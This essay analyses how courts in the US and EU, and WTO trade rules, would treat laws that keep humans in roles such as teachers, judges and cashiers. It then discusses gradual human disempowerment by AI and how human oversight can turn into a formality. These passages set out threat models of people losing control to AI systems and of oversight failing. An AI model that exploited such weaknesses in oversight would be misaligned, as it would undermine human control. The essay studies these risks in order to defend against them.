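US courts usually defer to legislatures on economic rules and review limits on speech strictly, with exceptions to both. The Louisiana monks won an economic case because the facts contradicted the state's reasons. In the drone-map case, a state won because the court treated a limit on selling information as a rule about conduct rather than speech. Much therefore depends on whether a court thinks a law restricts speech.

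*AGET Iraklis* suggests that a law will fail if its criteria are vague. Greek employers could not predict when the minister would block a layoff. A vague aim can survive if the rule itself is exact. France won its veil case with the aim of "living together", which the dissenting judges called vague, but people could tell what clothing the law banned. The French dignity ruling fits this distinction less well, because it lets a mayor ban any attraction that violates human dignity, and organisers have to guess which ones do. But a French court decided that case under French law, and no foreign company's free movement was at stake.

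Voters and governments ended or narrowed several of these restrictions after courts had upheld them. Arkansas voters repealed the crew laws, Hesse's parliament exempted automated shops, and India's government shortened its list of reserved cloth. By contrast, judges opened the casket trade in Tennessee and Louisiana, while Oklahoma's legislators kept it closed. One possible reason is that railways and supermarket chains know what a restriction costs them and can campaign against it, whereas most families buy a casket only a few times and may never learn that the law made it more expensive.

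### Which justifications weaken as AI improves

The case for a safety rule weakens as machines improve, because it depends on comparing them with people. The same is true of arguments from accuracy, such as those about bail decisions and diagnosis. Other justifications do not depend on how well the machine works. Even if the machines were perfect, an automated shop would still be open on a Sunday, an AI judge could never be a defendant, and a listener could not learn from an AI song what another person felt.

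Public opinion divides in a similar way. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations from a list of 940, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30 to 58 per cent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Support stayed low for clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because people thought that using AI in these jobs was wrong in itself. For cashiers, people already accepted more automation than AI could provide, which weakens the moral case for Rhode Island's checkout law.

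How long a law survives after its justification weakens depends on the court. Under rational basis review, it may survive indefinitely. Arkansas's rule requiring firemen, for example, outlasted steam engines. EU governments have less freedom. The directive on professions requires them to keep checking whether a restriction is proportionate, taking account of developments since they adopted it. A rule that was lawful because AI made dangerous mistakes could become unlawful once AI stopped making them. If a court treated the Illinois therapy ban as a restriction on speech, it would examine the evidence, so each successful trial of a chatbot could make the ban harder to defend.

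The more durable justifications also have problems. Once a supermarket had no staff, there was one fewer reason for the Sunday rule, and Hesse's parliament did not think the remaining ones were enough. Role-reversibility persuades only people who value it for its own sake. Refusing AI also means giving up more as AI gets better. If an AI could clear a three-year court backlog in a week, the argument for human judges would be just as sound, but fewer people would be willing to wait for one.

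Protecting jobs is an unusual justification because it gets stronger as machines improve and each one displaces more workers. But a society also loses more by not using a more productive machine.

### A human teacher in every primary classroom

Suppose a legislature requires every primary class, in state and private schools, to have a qualified human teacher in the room and in charge, but allows AI tutors to help. Suppose also that trials show AI tutors raise young children's test scores. A company wants to open private schools where AI gives the lessons and a low-paid adult keeps order, so it challenges the law.

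California has a looser version. On 30 June 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law requiring public school staff and contractors to be "natural people", according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026). Legislators had earlier removed much broader limits on educational technology from the bill.

Bills elsewhere vary in what they would prohibit. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11662* (2026) would let AI supplement lessons but not act as the "primary instructor", and it covers private schools too. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2400*, introduced in 2025, would have barred public schools from using AI to teach, even to supplement a teacher. Some authorities have restricted pupils' use of AI instead. New York City is barring generative AI through eighth grade, three months after Norway adopted a primary-school ban (Stan, 2026, *New York bans AI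 in primary school, three months after Norway did*). New Mexico, by contrast, required its youngest pupils to learn reading skills from an AI avatar called Amira, and parents are resisting, according to Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026).

The assumption about test scores is plausible, though the main trials involved older students:

- *Science revision.* *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI platform with pupils preparing for GCSEs, exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Those offered the platform averaged 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. But 31 per cent of pupils missed the final test, and more of them came from the comparison group, which may have distorted the result.
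- *Mathematics.* The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, studied 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils who had help from an AI model solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, against 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone.
- *University students.* In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points, from 56.3 per cent in the comparison group. Some of the benefit later faded, and students with AI may have been more likely to break the rules of the first test.
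- *Graduate admissions.* *StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour with an AI tutor improved scores on the GRE, an American admissions test, as much as an hour with a human tutor.

These trials compare AI with human tutors or with studying without AI. But the court would need to know what happens to a class of seven-year-olds when the teacher leaves.

### The law in an American court

The law would pass rational basis review easily. A legislator could reasonably think that a teacher will notice a child who is hungry or being bullied, and the company could not win by proving that AI tutors raise scores. Even a preamble about saving teachers' jobs would probably not invalidate the law, because judges can supply a better reason.

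Parents who preferred the company's schools could invoke their right to direct their children's education. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court relied on that right to strike down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools. But the Court also accepted that states may reasonably regulate private schools and their teachers. A rule that leaves private schools open and lets them use AI seems closer to such regulation than to Oregon's law.

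Free speech is a more serious objection, since teaching consists largely of talking. It has little force in public schools, where the state decides what to teach and whom to employ. In private schools, the state could not avoid the objection simply by classifying teaching as conduct rather than speech. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) warned in *Chiles* that a government allowed to classify talk therapy as conduct might do the same to "teaching or protesting".

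The state's best reply is that its law requires a person to be present but does not restrict what an AI tutor may tell the children. The Texas wording would be much harder to defend if a legislature applied it to private schools, because it would stop software from explaining fractions. A law would be even harder to defend if legislators wrote in its preamble that AI tutors teach the wrong values, because a court could then see the law as an attack on particular opinions and would probably apply strict scrutiny.

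A weaker law would be more likely to survive a court challenge. *Chiles* confirms that courts are generally more lenient when a state makes businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell. A state could therefore require private schools to tell parents how many hours a day AI teaches their children.

### The law under the European test

EU free-movement law mostly does not apply to state schools, because the Court of Justice does not treat publicly funded education as a service provided for payment. But a fee-charging company from another member state could bring a challenge.

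The government should prepare its justification before passing the law. Since the law would reserve teaching for people with a qualification, the European Parliament and Council's directive would probably require the government to assess whether it is proportionate. The state has the burden of proof. It does not have to commission a study, but it must analyse the risks objectively and support its reasons with specific evidence, including figures where possible.

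*Non-discrimination* is the easiest condition to meet. The law must treat foreign and domestic companies alike, and the state should recognise teaching qualifications from other member states.

The choice of *aim* matters much more than it does in the United States.

| Aim stated in the law | What the evidence would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | Pupils learn more with AI and a teacher than with AI alone | Fails if the teacher adds nothing to scores |
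| Teachers' jobs | The law protects workers, and retraining or other school jobs would not be enough | Legitimate aim, but hard to prove necessary |
| Pupils' safety | Teachers notice dangers that other adults and software miss | Plausible now, weaker as software improves |
| Learning to get on with other people | Children develop better socially when a teacher leads the class | Best chance, if the evidence exists |

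Supporters of California's bill mixed two of these justifications. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version quotes the argument that technology "does now and always will fall far short" of a trained teacher. A good enough AI tutor could disprove that. The same passage says that technology can never replace the trust that comes from human connection, a claim that higher test scores would not disprove. A European government would be wise to rely only on the second argument.

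The law must also be *suitable*, meaning it must contribute to its aim and pursue that aim consistently. If the state said that young children need a teacher's company but let online primary schools operate without teachers, judges could doubt that this was its real reason for the law. An exemption for a village that cannot recruit a teacher would be easier to defend, because the village might otherwise have no school.

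A loose definition of "teacher" could also defeat the law's purpose. GovTech reports that at Unbound Academy, a school operator that uses AI to direct instruction, core lessons take two hours a day or less and human educators act as "guides". A law with California's wording might allow a similar arrangement, because a guide is a natural person. If guides satisfied the law without teaching, the state could hardly argue that the law protected the bond between teacher and pupil.

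*Necessity* would probably decide the case. The company would propose milder rules, such as a trained adult in every room or a teacher for half the day. The directive is strictest on this point when a rule protects only consumers and the risk affects nobody else, because governments must then consider something less restrictive than reserving the activity, such as a protected title. If the government presented its law as protection for parents who buy education, the company could suggest a "taught by humans" label. The government would have a better answer if it said the law protected children, who do not choose their schools and who affect one another's development.

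The strongest evidence would come from a trial with three kinds of class, all using the same AI tutor. One would have a qualified teacher, another an untrained adult, and the third only someone on call for emergencies. If children with a teacher settled more quarrels themselves and missed fewer days of school, the law would have a good chance, even if test scores were equal in all three. If the untrained adults achieved the same results, the state could require an adult but would struggle to justify requiring a teacher. If neither the teachers nor the untrained adults made a difference, the law would fail as unsuitable.

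Unlike *Gebhard*, the directive's preamble also calls for governments to consider whether the benefit is worth the burden. That would matter if teachers were scarce, because a rule that left some children without a class would be harder to justify than one that cost money but put a teacher in every class.

### A trade complaint

Only governments can bring complaints at the WTO, so a foreign company would have to persuade its own government to act. The WTO's agreement on services does not cover schooling that a government provides without competing for customers. For private schools, a country has to let foreign suppliers in only if it has agreed to open the sector. The United States made no such commitment on primary education, while the EU agreed to open privately funded primary education, subject to some national reservations.

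An EU country that had opened the sector would have to deal with a 2005 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body. In Antigua's challenge to American bans on online gambling, the body held that completely banning the remote supply of a service amounts to setting a quota of zero. Requiring a teacher in the room could have the same effect on a foreign company that teaches only over the internet.

The country could answer that the law was necessary to protect public morals or public order. The Appellate Body accepted the morals argument for the gambling bans, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A country that let its own online schools teach young children without a teacher in the room could lose for the same reason.

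The government could reduce the risk by letting qualified people teach by video from abroad. Foreign companies could then compete by hiring human teachers, and the law would exclude only fully automated lessons. But if a teacher on video is enough, the government can no longer argue that children need an adult in the room.

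## Would such laws prevent human disempowerment?

A law that keeps a teacher in every classroom could survive in court and still do little to keep people in charge of their society. Whether it helps depends on why people have influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people have influence largely because institutions need them. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported that one researcher calls the risk of disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

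### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve machines that seize power, or people who use machines to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which nobody seizes anything. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
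3. If AI does the work and the thinking, institutions stop depending on people, and votes and purchases lose force as well.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than humans did.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so people who lose influence over one tend to lose it over the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to feed themselves.

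Employers pay wages because they need workers, and companies make what those workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and companies would have more reason to serve governments, other companies and the owners of AI. In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI can write and spread ideas without being harmed by them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep them reasonably content. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for paperwork and policing would have less reason to do so.

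These losses can make one another worse. For example, if voters want to protect jobs from AI, companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on lobbying and on changing voters' minds. If the law ends up weaker, their profits grow and they have more to spend next time. Nobody has to plan this, because each company or agency picks the cheaper option and those that refuse fall behind.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' instructions.

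Human disempowerment is so far a forecast. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* reported in October 2026 that an MIT study of more than 20 companies had found employees moving into supervisory roles, which is a much smaller change than humans losing control of society.

### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could affect the economy and concentrate power, doubts that humans would gradually be disempowered. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies, data centres and land, and would receive the income from them. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it. If people had the money, they would also decide which books and films succeeded.

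Davidson accepts that most people might lose out, since few own much capital. But he doesn't see how the heads of leading governments and AI companies would lose control of AI that did what they wanted. They are few, they could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have every reason to cooperate. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people hold extreme power, or AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe.

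One reply is that ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can still work, but a person who lived entirely on dividends would have nothing to fall back on if the government stopped protecting that income. Another reply is that culture shapes what buyers want, so even people with plenty of money may not judge independently what AI sells them.

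A third reply is that people can keep formal power but lose actual control. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how ministers spend them. The example supports this argument less than it seems to, because English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against one king and drove out another, and later kings knew the same could happen to them.

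Davidson seems right that the more likely result is that a few people hold power, at least if AI systems follow instructions. The difference may not matter much to most people, because they would lose their influence either way. But it affects what a law should try to do, because a rule that reserves jobs for humans in general might leave the richest few as powerful as before.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociologist's objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment, which he thinks treat technology as the cause of nearly everything and leave out how people respond. In those accounts, he argues, feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in real societies people strike, protest and change course. The restrictions on tills, trains and therapy are examples of such responses. But Minneapolis could not override its mayor's veto, and Hesse exempted its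 automated shops, so a backlash doesn't always last.

People often delegate without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the disaster would be losing influence with no realistic way of regaining it, and that more automation alone does not prove this has happened. A useful test of a law is therefore whether it helps people reverse a decision to rely on AI.

Davidson asks whether handing over decisions would be bad at all, since humans are selfish and make mistakes, and a well-designed AI might govern better. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Like the case for human judges, her objection is that good results don't give anyone authority. It wouldn't apply to a handover that people had voted for and could vote to reverse, but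 a government that depended on AI might find it hard to carry out the reversal.

### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking how much income goes to people and how many important decisions they still make. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. Laws that reserve roles for humans belong with these measures.

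The paper calls such limits "stopgaps". An effective limit makes somebody give up something valuable, so the pressure to weaken it rises as AI improves. The paper also proposes strengthening people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and through AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. For the longer run, it calls for research into how to keep a whole civilisation, not just one AI system, working for the people in it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

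Davidson dislikes this emphasis on keeping humans involved. He thinks that once there is strong evidence that AI can be trusted, preventing it from replacing people would probably do harm. The two positions are closer if the limits are treated as a way to gain time until such evidence exists. Such temporary limits should probably expire unless lawmakers renew them, but few of the laws about jobs work this way.

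### When human review becomes a formality

The critics whom Khan cites doubt that human review changes many decisions, and there is good evidence on their side.

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. If the figures are right, doctors approved every rejection but could hardly have read any of the files.

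People who take longer can still make mistakes through automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. The study was small, but the effects were large even though the participants were trained for this task.

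Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, and that the policies create false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

A reviewer with little control may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A minimum-wage monitor in a Minneapolis robotaxi could have ended up in the same position.

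Better rules can keep human review from becoming a formality. A legislature could cap the number of cases a reviewer handles each day, give the reviewer information that the AI system did not select, and forbid employers to punish reviewers for disagreeing with the system. A regulator could also insert known errors into the queue and publish how many the reviewers caught, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons.

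Speed is harder to fix. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when many AI agents deal with one another, oversight "saturates faster than humans can intervene". A person could still set limits in advance on what the agents may spend or sign, but could not approve each step.

Even with plenty of time, a conscientious reviewer learns to agree with an AI system that is right more often than they are, because overruling it usually makes the decision worse. Review is then a useful check on rare failures, but it gives the reviewer little influence over ordinary decisions.

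*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Deference is harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs about the world or value judgements that are not really their own. A judge who changes her mind because an AI system found a precedent she had missed is still using her own judgement.

### What a role lets its holder refuse

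A job gives its holder power over other people if the holder can refuse to do it and those people lose something as a result. Even a dull job can give this power. If Rhode Island's cashiers went on strike, a supermarket might have to turn off its self-checkouts too, because the law will tie the number of machines to the number of staffed tills. Managers could staff the tills, but only for a short time.

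This power would come from the statute, though. The supermarket would need cashiers because the state required them, and the state could drop that requirement, as Arkansas voters did for train crews. Kulveit and colleagues think people have influence because institutions actually need them. A reserved role replaces that need with a legal one. The legal need lasts only while citizens have enough political influence to keep the law, and that influence is what the law is meant to protect.

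Laws that protect human influence might still work even if they depend on that influence to survive. Constitutional rights are similar, since officials respect them partly because citizens would resist if they didn't. But this dependence suggests that ordinary statutes about ordinary jobs are weak protection. A role would be harder to abolish if a constitution guaranteed it, or if its holders kept skills that machines had not made useless.

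A society's ability to change its mind about relying on AI also depends on the skills its people keep. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each decision that bypasses people weakens an institution's ability to judge for itself, until people still have votes and formal authority but no longer know enough to contest what the machines do. A hospital whose doctors still diagnose some patients unaided could manage without its AI system for a while. Keeping people in practice matters less for running a supermarket till, which staff can easily relearn.

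The refusals that matter most for political power come from people who carry out a government's orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated forces would have obeyed unless somebody had designed them to disobey unlawful orders. The same reasoning applies to police, judges and the officials who count votes.

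Few of the laws discussed so far protect roles like these. Most concern shops, transport, trade and personal services, where voters notice automation. Italy's rule on judges is the clear exception. Requiring humans to make up a large part of the police might do more to prevent disempowerment than requiring staffed tills in every supermarket, provided officers could refuse unlawful orders without losing their jobs.

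People in such roles could still lose real influence. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If every official in a ministry takes advice from the same model, hundreds of officials may all give the same answer.

### Laws against AI persons, spouses and ministers

Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, which limits what it may own. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, along with animals and features of the environment. North Dakota amended its definition of a "person" to similar effect in 2023. Utah's law, which took effect in May 2024, forbids government bodies, including courts, from recognising AI as a legal person.

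Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is more detailed. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from having legal personhood, marrying a human or another AI, owning property, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of Ohio's legislative session on 31 December 2026.

These measures face little lobbying, and hardly anyone has a reason to sue over them, because no supermarket or patient loses anything when a state refuses to let software own a house. They might be much harder to pass in twenty years if companies have come to rely on AI owners by then, which is a good argument for acting early.

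These laws may not block the most likely route to disempowerment, however. Davidson sees no reason why competition would push people to give AI property of its own, since an investor can keep ownership while telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking what it does. Companies, which are already legal persons, offer another way around the laws. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American statutes a person could set up a company, put software in control of it and then withdraw. Ohio's ban on AI managers would make that harder, but a human director could still sign whatever the software proposed. That director could be sued, but might be another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions the software made.

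Marriage may allow a spouse to make medical decisions for their partner, inherit without a will and share property. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, tests the case for allowing marriage to an AI with the story of Brad, a lonely and wealthy novelist who has cut himself off from his family. He pays five million dollars for an AI companion with a lifetime warranty and comes to depend on it over several decades. Cheong assumes an AI much more reliable and emotionally capable than any that exists.

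She still argues against marriage. She thinks marriage does more than approve a private agreement, because it joins families, creates obligations among many people and leaves each partner vulnerable to the other. But the company that sells Brad's companion controls it, and can change its character or switch it off. She calls a relationship that depends on company policy and continued payments "a subscription". She would give people with such attachments specific legal rights, but not the full status of marriage.

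Her argument also shows how marriage could affect power. If a companion could inherit Brad's estate, the company that controlled the companion might in practice control the money. A rule against AI spouses would block inheritance through marriage, but Brad could still leave everything to the company in his will.

Cheong leaves open whether AI could ever have experiences, and accepts that the law would have to consider its interests if it did. Ohio's bill would declare AI nonsentient. A legislature can decide that AI has no rights, but it can't decide whether AI is sentient, and a false declaration could excuse serious mistreatment. The other bans don't depend on that declaration. A state could reserve property and public office for humans to protect human self-government, whatever its legislators believed about AI sentience.

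In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services site, as a minister who would keep corruption out of public contracts. Opponents called the appointment unconstitutional. It changed less in law than it seemed to, because the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella had the title while a politician kept the authority, the reverse of cases where a human reviewer holds the title but a machine decides. Power over contracts would then rest largely with whoever set Diella's criteria and maintained the software, and voters would find those people harder to identify than a minister. A ban on AI ministers would at least prevent that confusion about who holds power.

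### When one country restricts AI and another does not

A law that keeps people influential within their country could still weaken that country internationally. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that forgo AI will lose influence to those that use it.

Two hypothetical economies start at equal size. One restricts AI widely and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other does not and grows by 5 per cent. After *t* years, the slower economy's share of their joint output is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.02)^*t*). After 25 years, the slower economy is 1.64 times its original size and the faster one 3.39 times, so the slower one's share has fallen from a half to about a third. The table shows this share for other growth rates and periods, with the slower economy always growing by 2 per cent.

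| Growth of the faster economy | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 48% | 44% | 38% |
| 5% a year | 43% | 33% | 19% |
| 10% a year | 32% | 13% | 2% |

People in the slower country are still 64 per cent better off after 25 years if the population stays the same. Their loss is relative, and it matters most for military strength, bargaining over trade, and deciding whose technology and rules other countries adopt.

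The illustration assumes that restrictions cause the entire difference in growth and that the difference lasts for decades. Either assumption could be wrong. The slower country could import cheap goods and new medicines from the faster one, or copy its methods later, and either would narrow the gap. AI might also cause crises that slow the faster country down.

Most importantly, a restriction may reduce a country's output once without lowering its growth rate. If human judges and Sunday closing permanently reduced output by one per cent, and the two economies otherwise grew at the same speed, the restricting country would still have 49.7 per cent of the total after 25 years. Only broad limits on AI in research, manufacturing or energy would produce results close to the 5 per cent row. A country can therefore reserve quite a few roles for humans without falling far behind if it chooses ones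 that contribute little to growth. Soldiers are an exception, because an army that requires human judgement might lose to one that doesn't, however fast the economy grows.

A treaty could remove much of the competitive pressure. The founders of the International Labour Organization, which sets international labour standards, argued in 1919 that any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle to others that wish to improve theirs. Countries have since ratified many of its conventions, but they may decline any they dislike, and enforcement is weak. An agreement on AI would be harder to check than one on working hours, since an inspector cannot easily see whether a person or a model made a decision. Davidson is more optimistic because only a few states lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have something to lose by cheating.

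Border rules could protect a country's home market. The EU's carbon border charge makes importers of steel and cement pay for emissions, so that foreign producers do not gain by avoiding European climate costs. A similar charge could apply to goods or services made without the human involvement that domestic firms must provide. It would raise prices for consumers and invite complaints under trade law, and it would not protect the country's exporters or its army.

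With redistribution, a country could use AI freely, keep up with its rivals and share the proceeds among its citizens, so that they would not need protected jobs for an income. They might still lose their influence, however.

### Dependants, owners and incumbents

Critics can argue that protected roles would themselves disempower people, because a worker whose job exists only because of a law depends on the politicians who maintain it. India has reserved some kinds of cloth for hand weavers for more than seventy years, and most of the weavers are still poor. If machines outperformed people at almost everything, a whole population might be in this position, doing work that nobody needed and hoping that the government would continue to require it. It might be more honest, and waste less of people's time, to pay them and let them choose what to do.

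But a guaranteed income also makes people dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues note that this would give the state new power over citizens, since it could cut the income or attach conditions. People in reserved roles can at least stop working, which gives them leverage that people living on a state payment lack.

*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use called a token tax, compares the danger of human disempowerment to the situation in states funded by oil. Governments that don't need their citizens' taxes have less reason to serve them. The paper argues that legislatures should pass the tax before AI removes their incentive to do so. It exaggerates in saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments spend heavily on their citizens but still give them little say, which is more relevant to AI than poverty would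 be. Norway is a more hopeful case because it was already a democracy when it found oil, and voters still control the government that invests the money. This suggests that timing and institutions matter more than where the money comes from, though Norway also still taxes wages, which a government could not do in a fully automated economy.

Shared ownership might be safer than an annual payment. If every citizen held voting shares in AI companies, a government would have to take away property to silence them, which is more conspicuous than cutting a payment. Owners can also replace a company's directors. But small shareholders seldom vote. Duvenaud's interview also describes a longer-term threat: people might come to think it irresponsible to spend resources on "legacy" humans when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings. Shares would offer little protection if that view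 prevailed among the people who write property law.

For most people, shared ownership and income would probably do more than reserved jobs, since they reach everyone and do not require inefficient work. But they don't replace human judges, police or election officials, who are valuable because they can refuse to cooperate. A country could share the income from automated shops and factories and still keep humans in those roles.

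Restrictions can also strengthen those who are already powerful. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of companies of using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. His complaint is about rules on who may build or own AI, so it doesn't apply directly to a law requiring human cashiers. But human-involvement rules can also keep out competitors, because a large company can afford the lawyers, reviewers and licensed staff they require, while a new company may not be able to. Professional bodies gain too, as therapists do in Illinois.

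The state may gain the most power from such laws. Employers will want to stay on good terms with a minister who can forbid layoffs or license every use of AI. Enforcement adds to this power, because inspectors would need to see how people work on their computers to check that a judge reached her own decision or that a composer wrote his own song. A government with that access would know a great deal about its citizens, and could use AI to read it all.
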